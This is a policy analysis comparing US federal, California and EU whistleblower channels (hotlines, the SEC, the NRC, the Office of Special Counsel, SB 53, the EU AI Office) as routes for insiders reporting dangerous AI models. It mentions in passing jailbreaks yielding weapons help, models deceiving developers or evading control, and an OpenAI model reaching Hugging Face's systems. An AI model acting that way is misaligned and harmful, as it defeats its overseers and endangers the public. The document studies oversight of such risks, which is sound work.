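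Older figures show a similar pattern. Between October 2021 and March 2022, the Hotline received more than 8,000 allegations, opened 3,485 cases and referred all of those cases to an investigative component, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon recovered millions from contractors using tip line, report shows* (2022).

The number of cases opened is a poor measure of how well the Hotline performs. Some of the remaining contacts are repeat calls about the same thing, and others come from people who have reached the wrong agency or have no evidence. An opened case means only that someone else now has the file. The fact sheet does not report how long the Hotline takes to close a case, or how often a referral leads to a correction.

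The DoD Office of Inspector General's main report to Congress, the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), doesn't fill this gap. It covers April to September 2025, and its table of contents lists no section on the Hotline. It does report that the office completed 16 administrative investigations of senior officials' misconduct, reprisals against whistleblowers and restrictions on service members. That number can't be compared with the thousands of Hotline cases, most of which probably went to other parts of the department.

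The report emphasizes money much more, citing $8 returned to the government for every $1 spent on the office. The health department's inspector general likewise claims $12.70 in expected recoveries and receivables per dollar, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Federal healthcare watchdog reports $5.6B in recoveries, savings*. An AI hotline would score very poorly on this measure, because the government would recover nothing if the evaluator's report persuaded her company to withdraw a dangerous model.

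The subjects are different too. Of the allegations in the Defense Department's referred cases, 31% concern personal misconduct and ethics, 22% personnel matters, 15% reprisal and restriction, 10% procurement and contracts, and 7% crime. The published list has no category for technical hazards, so a report like the evaluator's would probably fall under "other". Sending AI reports to an existing hotline like this would save money, but its screeners would have little experience with them.

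The Defense Department's inspector general receives reports from both companies and their workers, an arrangement worth copying. In addition to the hotline, the office runs a programme through which contractors report their own violations, and it received 410 disclosures.

Other hotlines vary widely in size. The health department's hotline received 95,776 contacts from October 2025 to March 2026, and staff reviewed 40,815 of them for possible investigation. The department's inspector general completed 881 investigations in the same six months, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *OIG issues Spring 2026 Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), and some of those presumably began without a tip. The HUD Office of Inspector General, the housing department's watchdog, received and reviewed 12,724 complaints between April and September 2025. The GAO Office of Inspector General (2026) processed 51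 substantive complaints in six months.

An AI hotline that served only workers might resemble the smallest of these, because there are few frontier developers and few of their employees see dangerous test results. If the government advertised the number to everyone, it could easily receive thousands of complaints about chatbots, and a screener would have to pick out the evaluator's report from among them.

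GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) provides good audit evidence on screening. The committee, which handles complaints about inspectors general themselves, received 16,245 complaints from fiscal year 2021 through the first half of fiscal 2025. They resulted in 460 cases for review, fewer than 3% of the total, and the committee completed 15 investigation reports.

Those ratios alone are weak evidence, since a body like this may attract many complaints it has no power to handle. GAO's findings about procedure are more worrying. A programme manager makes the first decision on each complaint, and the committee's policy calls for a second review of any that seem frivolous. GAO found that the committee had not consistently reviewed the manager's decisions and often failed to meet its own requirements for timeliness and documentation.

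A second look matters most for unusual reports. If one person can discard a complaint and nobody checks, the organisation never learns how many good reports it has thrown away. A hurried screener could mistake the evaluator's report for a frivolous one because it uses unfamiliar vocabulary and describes no broken law.

### What fraud cases can show

Supporters of whistleblower laws often cite figures on fraud. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5%. They take these numbers from a 2018 law review article, so the data are at least eight years old. The original source is probably the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body that surveys fraud investigators about cases they have worked on.

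A survey of that kind covers only frauds that somebody discovered and an investigator examined, so it can't show what share of all fraud comes to light through a tip. Not every tip is a hotline report, either. An employee might tell a manager instead, and some tips come from customers or suppliers. The numbers are decent evidence that people often notice what auditors miss, but much weaker evidence that opening a hotline would lead to more discoveries.

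These figures apply even less well to AI risk. A fraudster hides the fraud from the company, so a tip may be how the company finds out. The 40% figure measures the detection of such hidden wrongdoing, whereas the evaluator's managers already know about the risk she would report.

Results are also harder to check. An investigator who receives a tip about false invoices can compare them with bank records and work out how much money is missing. Someone who receives the evaluator's transcript has to judge how much the model would help a real attacker, and experts may disagree. If the government acts on her report and no attack follows, nobody will know whether the report prevented one.

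GAO describes tips and disclosures from the public, including workers, as an important source of information for agencies that enforce the law or issue regulations. But Congress cannot use fraud statistics to predict how many serious AI reports to expect, or how many of them a hotline would catch.

### Does a hotline only move reports along?

The first argument for a hotline is its low cost. TSA estimated $82,290 a year for additions to an existing call centre. An AI hotline would cost more because it would need better security and more expensive staff, but its cost would still be tiny compared with the $100 million a year that the Great American AI Act draft would authorise for CAISI.

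A hotline should also be quick to open, though formal rulemaking can delay it. Congress required TSA to publish a draft rule and take public comment, and the receipts took almost four years. An agency could open an inbox much sooner if Congress let it take reports while writing the detailed rules.

A hotline is easy to publicize in principle, since a single number fits on a poster or in an employee handbook, but publicity costs money. The public transportation statute that matches the rail law requires the government to tell the public about the reporting process, while the rail law does not. TSA covered all of these laws in one rule and still gave up its plan for extensive publicity.

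The main objection to a hotline is that it only passes reports to other offices. The Integrity Committee's troubles give this some support. Cheryl Mason, who chairs the inspectors general's council, told GAO that the committee relies on other inspectors general for its investigations, and that this "decentralized model" and regular changes of leadership had contributed to delays and inconsistencies, according to Government Executive (2026). As chair, Mason has reason to blame the structure instead of her colleagues, and the structure doesn't explain why the committee failed to check its own intake decisions. Still, a committee that depends on others to investigate can't easily make them work faster.

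An AI hotline would be in a worse position than the Integrity Committee, which can at least send a case to trained investigators. The hotline's screener would have to choose between the Commerce Department, the FBI and several others, none of which would have a duty to act. The screener, rather than the evaluator, would then have to guess which official could help.

I think the objection is right about a hotline on its own, but a hotline could still be useful. A well-informed screener would guess better than the evaluator could, and could send one secure copy of the jailbreak to one place so that she wouldn't have to write to five. The dated record would also make it harder for officials to claim later that nobody had warned them.

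Those benefits depend on who answers the hotline. TSA planned for one employee to handle about 530 extra reports a year. An AI hotline for insiders might well receive fewer, but the person reading them would need to understand a transcript about pathogens well enough to know whom to alert right away.

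## How does a designated office work, and how well do existing ones perform?

A designated office can assess a report only if its staff understand it. The federal government has long had such offices for securities fraud, nuclear safety and wrongdoing inside its own agencies. They can do much more than a hotline, but even an agency with investigators and legal powers can fail to make use of a good warning.

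### The warnings about Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, paying existing clients with money from new ones, until he confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general reported in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992 that should have made its staff question whether Madoff was trading at all. The staff conducted three examinations and two investigations but did not find the fraud.

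The most detailed complaints came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst whose employer wanted him to match Madoff's returns. He worked out that nobody could earn them honestly and told the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. His 2005 submission listed about 30 red flags. Staff in the Boston office took it seriously and passed it to New York. The enforcement lawyers there doubted him almost immediately, partly because he was neither Madoff's employee nor an investor. According to the inspector general, these lawyers were inexperienced and did not appreciate his analysis. They spent much of their time on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser.

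In 2006 Madoff gave SEC lawyers his account number at the depository that would have held the shares he claimed to own. A call to the depository might have exposed him. He expected the lawyers to make that call, find no trades and arrest him within days, but nobody called. Earlier, two SEC offices had examined his firm at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of the teams. The inspector general found no evidence that personal or financial ties to Madoff had influenced the staff.

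The SEC had nearly everything that a hotline lacks, including subpoena power and a written explanation of the fraud. But the people handling the complaint didn't understand it well enough to know which fact to check. An AI office could fail the same way. If its staff couldn't follow the evaluator's transcript, they might spend months asking whether her company had filed the right documents. A biosecurity expert could run her prompts on the public model in an afternoon and see whether they worked, but would need longer to judge how much the answers would help an attacker.

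### What the SEC built afterwards

After the Madoff fraud, the SEC put tips from all its offices into one database and assigned a unit of its Enforcement Division to sort them. In 2010, Congress added a reward programme in section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects if their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million.

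When someone submits a tip through the SEC's website, enforcement staff consider how specific and credible it is and whether it relates to an open case. They may assign it to investigators, send it elsewhere, or do nothing. The sender gets a submission number but may never learn what happened, because the SEC keeps its investigations confidential.

The SEC's Office of the Whistleblower runs the reward programme, answers whistleblowers' questions and assesses their claims for money, but it doesn't investigate companies. (Under the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, reporting to the SEC also affects a whistleblower's protection from retaliation.) If Congress copied only this office for AI, the evaluator could ask about her rights, but no one would be responsible for testing the model.

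In fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, the SEC received about 26,000 whistleblower tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people. The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) sets these figures beside those for earlier years:

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | SEC enforcement actions | Whistleblower awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 784 | About $600 million |
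| 2024 | 24,000 | 583 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 456 | About $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 348 | About $158 million |

Over these years, tips rose by 44% and enforcement actions fell by 56%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins argues that the number of cases is not the most telling measure, and his enforcement director says the agency is deliberately focusing on serious violations. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, points instead to a lean enforcement staff, merged field offices and disbanded units.

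The awards don't show what share of tips succeed, because an award can come years after the tip, and a useful tip earns nothing if the sanctions are too small. The number of awards rose from 48 in 2025 to 65 in 2026, but Smoak (2026), writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still thinks the SEC has become stingier with them (*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*).

The number of tips is also misleading, because two people sent about 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Without them, tips rose from roughly 10,000 to 15,000, a much steeper increase than in the total. Whistleblowers are also only one source of the reports the agency receives. It received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

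The workload may grow as more people use chatbots to write their complaints. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers say AI is causing a surge of tips, some of which may turn into compelling cases. The SEC's total for 2026 doesn't show a surge, but two senders submit so many tips that a change in their volume could easily hide one.

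The SEC's experience shows how much a whistleblower can contribute after the first report. In one fiscal 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified witnesses and documents, and helped them prepare subpoenas. The evaluator could similarly tell an AI office which tests to request from her company and what a bad result looks like, but only if the office assigned her report to somebody who would talk to her. Even a large programme doesn't get every tip to an investigator. The SEC sometimes denies an award because nobody gave the claimant's information to enforcement staff.

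### The nuclear allegation programme

The closest existing match for an AI reporting channel is the allegation programme at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power reactors and other users of radioactive material. The programme combines a hotline with an office. The reports it receives often concern technical hazards, and many come from insiders at a small number of sites.

The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC authority over its licensees, but the agency wrote its own procedure for handling allegations, in an internal rulebook called Management Directive 8.8. The directive defines an allegation as an unproven assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity the NRC regulates. The word "inadequacy" should let a worker report an unsafe practice without naming a rule it breaks.

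A nuclear worker can call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) toll-free safety hotline, write to the agency, or talk to an NRC inspector stationed at her plant. Staff separate her report into individual concerns, since a faulty valve and a falsified maintenance record might need different specialists. A review board of managers and technical staff decides how to check each concern. The board can send inspectors, bring in the agency's investigators if it suspects deliberate wrongdoing, or ask the company for an explanation. Technical staff then assess the evidence, including any answer from the company, and the NRC writes to the worker about what it found.

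If the evaluator had worked at a reactor, an engineer would probably have read her report, and she would have received a reply. The NRC might still have exposed her by asking her employer for an explanation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Each allegation typically contains one to three concerns. In 2024, the agency substantiated 18% of reactor concerns and 39% of concerns about other users of nuclear materials, though some concerns were still open. The five-year averages were about 22% and 47%.

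Those rates are respectable for a channel that accepts anonymous reports and doesn't require proof. They don't show how many of the remaining concerns were false, because a true concern can be too vague to check. In 2024 the NRC received an anonymous report that workers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois were afraid to speak up, but the report didn't have enough detail for the staff to evaluate it. The rates also don't measure severity, since a substantiated concern could be a serious hazard or a minor lapse.

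Like the Defense Department's inspector general, the NRC receives reports from companies as well as workers. Licensees acting in their official capacity submitted 48% of the concerns about wrongdoing in 2024, often to notify the NRC of their own internal investigations.

### What the NRC learned from counting reports

Because one office keeps all the reports, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can use the number of reports as a warning sign. Its staff compare each reactor site's total with the median, which was three allegations in 2024, and allow for the size of the workforce. They examine a two-reactor site more closely if workers and anonymous sources submit more than three times the median number of allegations.

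The Saint Lucie plant in Florida passed that threshold in 2024, when allegations from people on site rose from 4 to 20. Many described a workplace where people felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. One NRC team interviewed 12 people in engineering, maintenance and other departments and found that they felt free to speak. A specialist then led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department and found that, because of senior managers' behavior, most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own chain of command.

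This is probably the strongest evidence in the NRC's report for having an office. A hotline that forwarded each complaint separately might have produced 20 small inquiries, and an inspector who spoke to the wrong dozen people would have found nothing. NRC inspectors returned in December 2024 and March 2025, and found no new problems on the second visit. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which also counts allegations from outside sources, shows allegations about Saint Lucie falling from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025 and 2 in the first half of 2026. The fall could mean that the workplace improved or that workers gave up on reporting.

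An AI office could look for similar patterns. One report that managers overruled a safety test might reflect an ordinary disagreement, but four such reports from the same company in the month before a release would justify a visit.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes monthly tables of the allegations it receives, including how many are open and how many were substantiated. A separate table covers substantiated allegations that led to regulatory action, such as a violation or an order. The NRC withholds figures for most small licensees because a company with few workers could more easily identify who had reported it. The same would be true of an AI developer with a small test team. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) publishes nothing comparable for rail and trucking workers.

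The NRC keeps some responsibility for the reports it refers to others. Thirty-nine states regulate certain nuclear materials under agreements with the agency, which sends them concerns about the companies they oversee and then audits the states. In 2024, NRC review teams examined 85 of the 182 allegations that 13 state programmes had received, and concluded that the states consistently responded promptly and appropriately. This is a good answer to the worry that a hotline only moves reports along, because the office that refers a report can also check what the recipient did with it.

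### Where the nuclear comparison falls short

The programme is much weaker on retaliation. Discrimination, the NRC's term for punishing a worker who raises safety concerns, was the largest category of concern in 2024. By the end of April 2025, the agency had not substantiated any of the 2024 cases. Most of those that warranted investigation were still open, and an investigation can take up to a year. In 83% of the cases it had closed after finding enough evidence to proceed, the worker withdrew before the agency reached a conclusion.

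Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the NRC, which calls the programme "an effective tool" in its report. Its statistics count the concerns that staff substantiated but don't show whether staff wrongly dismissed any others, so the Madoff complaints would have appeared in them as closed cases.

The bigger difference is that the NRC was already a regulator with engineers, inspectors and detailed safety requirements when it took in these reports. It can send inspectors into a plant and penalise the owner. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier AI developers. Congress could fairly easily copy the NRC's review board and its practice of replying to whoever sent the report, but an AI office without access to a company's models and test results would have to rely on whatever evidence the evaluator brought.

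### The Special Counsel's disclosure process

The Office of Special Counsel, an agency of about 123 people, relies less on technical inspectors. It receives disclosures from federal employees and requires the agency concerned to investigate. (It is unrelated to the Justice Department special counsels who conduct criminal investigations.) Employees of AI companies can't use it, but Congress could borrow its procedure, set out in section 1213 of title 5 of the U.S. Code.

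An employee may disclose lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, censorship of research, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The office has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the disclosure is correct. This standard is harder to meet than the reasonable belief required for legal protection, so the law can protect an employee even if the office declines to pursue her disclosure. The office must tell her why it declined.

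If the disclosure passes, the Special Counsel sends it to the head of the agency, who must investigate and report back. According to the Office of Special Counsel's *OSC's 2024 Accomplishments Include Record Breaking Results and First Ever Actions* (2025), the report is due by law within 60 days, though the office can grant extensions. The office's lawyers check whether the agency's findings are complete and reasonable, and the employee can comment on them. The Special Counsel then sends the report and her comments to the President and the relevant committees of Congress, and posts them online.

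The process can expose hazards. Employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration disclosed that their agency had labelled active mines in US Pacific territories as "abandoned", which let it skip inspections that federal law requires. The investigation confirmed this, and before it ended, the Labor Department's inspector general issued an alert about urgent concerns for miners' safety.

But very few disclosures get that far. The Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* shows a record 2,535 new disclosures and 23 referrals to agency heads, or 0.9%. In fiscal 2022, the office made 27 referrals from 928 disclosures, or 2.9%.

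The Law Office of Justin Schnitzer's *Federal Whistleblower Oversight Has Functionally Collapsed, New 14-Year Data Analysis Reveals* (2026) reports that the referral rate has fallen 88% since 2018. It counts 27 referrals in 2025, four more than the office's own table, but either number gives a rate of about 1%. "Collapsed" may be too strong for recent years. Annual referrals have stayed between 19 and 28 since fiscal 2022, so the rate has fallen mainly because far more people are filing.

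It is still hard to explain why referrals have held steady while disclosures have almost tripled. Perhaps the new disclosures are much weaker, or perhaps the office can handle only about two dozen referrals a year and has become stricter to stay within that limit. The published figures fit both explanations.

Agencies confirm most of the disclosures they have to investigate. The office sent 49 agency reports to the President and Congress in fiscal 2025, and 30 of them substantiated the disclosure at least in part. Over four years, 153 of 236 did, or 65%. This suggests that the test selects good cases, but also that the office could reasonably refer more. With about two-thirds of investigated disclosures confirmed, it has probably turned away some that an investigation would have confirmed.

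Agencies often miss their deadline. In fiscal 2024 the office began to publish a list of referrals it had been waiting on for more than 60 days. By FEDweek's figures, the first version listed 39 across the government, more than the office referred in that whole year. They included eight at the Department of Homeland Security, eight at Veterans Affairs and five at Transportation. Although the Special Counsel can put public pressure on a late agency, it cannot take over the agency's investigation.

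The design is weaker for AI because the head of an AI company, unlike an agency head who investigates her own department, does not answer to the President and Congress for the result. The evaluator's managers also already know what her tests showed. Congress could require the company to investigate and give the office a signed explanation, which would at least make it hard for executives to claim ignorance later. But the office would need someone who could judge whether the explanation made sense.

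### The three offices side by side

| | SEC | NRC | Office of Special Counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates reports itself? | Yes, through its Enforcement Division | Yes, though it may ask the company to respond | No, the agency concerned investigates |
| Technical staff | Lawyers, accountants and market specialists | Engineers and inspectors | Mainly lawyers |
| Duty to reply to the sender | Little, unless she claims an award | Yes, under agency policy, if it knows who she is | Yes, including reasons for declining |
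| Power to compel | Subpoenas and enforcement cases | Inspections, orders and penalties | Can require an agency to investigate and report, but not to fix the problem |
| Reports in the latest year | About 26,000 (fiscal 2026) | 261 (2024) | 2,535 (fiscal 2025) |

Of these offices, the NRC receives the fewest reports and gives them the most technical attention. This may be partly luck, since it covers a small industry. But its jurisdiction is also clearly defined and it offers no bounty, so it attracts fewer speculative reports than the SEC. An AI office could likewise have an expert read each insider's report if it kept complaints from the general public in a separate queue.

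### What an office costs

The Office of Special Counsel had a budget of $31.6 million in fiscal 2025, almost 400 times what TSA expected to spend on its reporting rule. Most of that money pays for other work, such as investigating retaliation against federal employees. Disclosures made up about a quarter of the office's new cases, so a proportional share of the budget would be around $8 million. The office probably spends less than that on disclosures, because it describes personnel complaints as its most time-consuming work.

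An AI office might need less money for intake, because it would receive fewer reports, but more for each employee, because it would have to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they were assessing. It would also need secure computers for testing dangerous prompts. These costs seem modest for a federal programme, although Congress would have to fund them every year, even when the office received no alarming reports.

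Delay is harder to accept. If the office used the Special Counsel's deadlines, 105 days could pass before anyone had to answer the evaluator's report, even without an extension, and her company's model would be on sale the whole time. The office would need a faster route for reports of imminent danger, and someone on duty with the authority to use it.

An office can also process disclosures too quickly. The Office of Special Counsel received 9,820 new cases of all kinds in fiscal 2025, 57% more than the year before and about 80 per staff member. It still processed 97% of disclosures within 45 days and ended the year with fewer open disclosures than it had at the start. That is impressive if the staff found a more efficient way to read them, but if they closed doubtful cases sooner, they may have missed real warnings, which no table records. Hampton Dellinger, then the Special Counsel, had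 already warned that the office would need more resources if its caseload kept growing, according to Federal News Network's *Office of Special Counsel has ‘growing staffing concerns’ amid record caseload*.

The most serious objection to an office is that a hostile or indifferent government could disable the channel by changing one appointment or one budget line. POGO, a watchdog group, calls the Office of Special Counsel a vital outside channel for employees who distrust their own agency's inspector general. Its *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* recounts that President Trump fired the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, without cause in February 2025. The law allowed a president to remove the Special Counsel only for cause, but an appeals court let the firing take effect and Dellinger gave up his legal challenge. Jamieson Greer, who was also the US Trade Representative,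 became acting Special Counsel and left much of the work to a deputy.

The office's position on at least one major dispute changed with its leadership. It challenged some of the administration's mass firings of probationary employees under Dellinger, but under Greer it filed a brief against the employees, arguing that the firings were not a prohibited personnel practice. The disclosure figures show no equally sharp change, since referrals were higher in fiscal 2025 than in 2023, under the previous administration. But the figures don't show which disclosures the office chose to refer, or how many employees decided not to approach it.

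An office can lose its capacity even if nobody intends to capture it. During one government shutdown, the SEC told people in *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown* to send urgent tips only through its electronic portal. An online form can keep accepting reports when there are almost no staff to read them. A hotline would be just as vulnerable to this, but the danger is greater with an office because workers, companies and other agencies come to depend on it. For example, the FBI might stop maintaining its own AI contacts if it assumed that a specialist unit would call about anything important.

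If Congress added an office to S. 1792 and kept the bill's long list of lawful recipients, the evaluator could still take her results to a congressional committee or the Attorney General if the office failed to answer.

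## What have California and the European Union built for AI reports?

California and the European Union already run channels that can receive reports about AI. In California, the Attorney General, the state's emergency services office and AI companies each receive some of the reports. The EU's specialist AI regulator runs an online inbox for them. Both systems are about a year old and too new to show results.

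### Whom California protects, and for which dangers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts extra duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers raised that figure from $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

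In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Of the two, only OpenAI had enough revenue to count as large. Other companies have probably passed the threshold since then with newer models, but a worker may struggle to tell whether her employer is one of them if it keeps its computing figures secret.

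SB 53 protects reports of danger only when they come from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute thinks a court could read this to include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on the safety team who handle catastrophic risks. An evaluator who runs biosecurity tests should qualify under either reading, but a software engineer who came across a transcript of those tests might not.

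The covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

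- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The evaluator's results fit the first item well. She wouldn't have to name a broken rule or wait to see how her managers responded, as she might have to under S. 1792. But she would need grounds for thinking that an attack could hurt more than 50 people. SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from other sources, so her company might argue that the model only repeated what anyone could find in a library. Her case would be stronger if her tests had compared the model's answers with what a person could find without it.

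Many serious dangers fall outside the definition. An employee who warned the state that a model might help someone poison 40 people would have no protection under the danger rule. Nor would one who warned that a criminal gang could direct a model to shut down hospital computers, however many patients might die, because the law covers a cyberattack only if it happens without meaningful human oversight. The Institute also worries about a model that could cause hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. It calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented and notes that New York protects workers who report a danger to even one person.

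Contractors are outside the law too, so SB 53 would not protect the evaluator if she worked for an outside testing firm.

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company left the evaluator's results out of its summary, or had promised in its framework not to release such a model, the evaluator and the engineer would probably both have a violation to report. If the company described the results honestly and had written a looser framework, the evaluator would have to rely on the danger rule, and the engineer might have nothing to rely on.

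### California's separate routes

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The Institute warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The phrase does seem to cover CAISI, but the wording of S. 1792 may not. SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to the press.

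The evaluator may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. It is a hotline in the strict sense because the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. SB 53 sets no deadline for acknowledging the evaluator's report and doesn't require anyone in state government to tell her what happened to it.

The hotline works best when the evaluator can identify a violation. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking SB 53's publication, reporting or honesty rules, or for ignoring its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the Institute finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene in dangers that involve no violation of law, and no federal authority with established jurisdiction over them. The hotline's staff could accept the evaluator's report about such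 a danger but have no obvious place to send it.

She can also report inside the company. A large developer must run a process through which covered employees can report dangers and violations anonymously. It must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

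This partly gives the signatories of the 2024 open letter the way to reach the board that they wanted. It could help the evaluator if her managers had kept her results from the directors. But the company is still investigating itself, and the Institute points out that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the sender. An employee may use the internal process if she acts in good faith, but to claim retaliation later, she needs reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the process correctly, lose her anonymity and her job, and have no claim under SB 53.

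Strangely, the evaluator has a right to regular news from the company that released the model but no right to any from the state.

California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (OES), handles incident reporting. A frontier developer must tell OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to OES, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Large developers also send OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

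The evaluator could make little use of this route. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and nobody has yet misused her company's model. A jailbreak does not fit the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 also leaves OES off the list of people to whom a covered employee can report a danger, so it would protect her for writing to OES only if her letter disclosed a violation.

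Employees' warnings go to the Attorney General, while companies' reports go to OES. Each may pass reports to other state agencies, the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but neither has to, so an OES official could read a reassuring summary from a developer without learning that an employee had sent the Attorney General contrary test results. The Institute wants the two agencies to work closely together and to get specialist help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has less of this problem because it receives both kinds of report itself.

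### What the state has put into operation

Before California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) opened its reporting channel, the lawyers Gray and Noveroske told companies to use the contact details on the office's website. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* now links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments, but the page lists no category for an employee's warning about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

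The Attorney General does not appear to have a separate page or form for AI workers, so the evaluator would probably have to use the general hotline. Her employer must at least tell her about her rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending her one every year. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but praises the posting of rights. The notices are also a cheap form of publicity, since the companies pay for them.

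The AI hacking incidents of summer 2026 showed the limits of SB 53's incident rules. No one is known to have been killed or injured when an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California unless the model's behaviour met the test for deception. Supporters of tighter regulation want a lower threshold for reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend how companies could report "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

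The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists proposals to protect contractors and former employees, expand incident reporting, and cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. Another proposal would let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. None of this is law yet, and legislators can't propose new bills until they return on 7 December.

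The wider protection would help an evaluator at an outside testing firm. The shutdown power might matter more, because it would let state officials act on a warning even if the company had broken no rule, provided that lawmakers allowed them to use the power before anyone was hurt. But none of the listed proposals would require the Attorney General to assess or answer an employee's report.

In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. His office is evidently willing to take a frontier developer to court. But the lawsuit is little evidence of how well the hotline works, because nothing public indicates that an employee's report led to it.

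### The EU AI Office's inbox

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for those models and opened a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first specialised AI whistleblowing channel in the world. (AIWI is the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advised on the tool's policies and so is not a neutral judge of them.)

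The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people professionally connected to the providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. An evaluator at an outside testing firm could therefore report to the AI Office, even though SB 53 would not protect her in California.

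Staff can question anonymous senders through the tool's two-way inbox, where senders can also check the progress of their reports. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It aims to explain its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, and the office needs the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

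Members of the public have to use a different form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which requires their names and contact details and doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain about those duties through a third channel, which also isn't anonymous. Because the public's complaints are kept separate, three people have a reasonable chance of reading everything that insiders send.

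The tool is mainly for reports of AI Act violations. In the invitation AIWI quotes, the Commission also welcomes information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Staff would apparently read a warning about a danger that involves no violation, and could refer it to a national channel. But the office can't use the AI Act against a company that has complied with it.

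The EU Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches in certain fields of EU law, was not due to cover AI Act violations automatically until 2 August 2026. Before then, people who used the EU's reporting tool had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless their report also concerned a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* criticised this gap for leaving early whistleblowers exposed to retaliation. AIWI argued that the Directive already applied because the AI Act is itself a product safety law, but few workers would want to risk their jobs on that argument.

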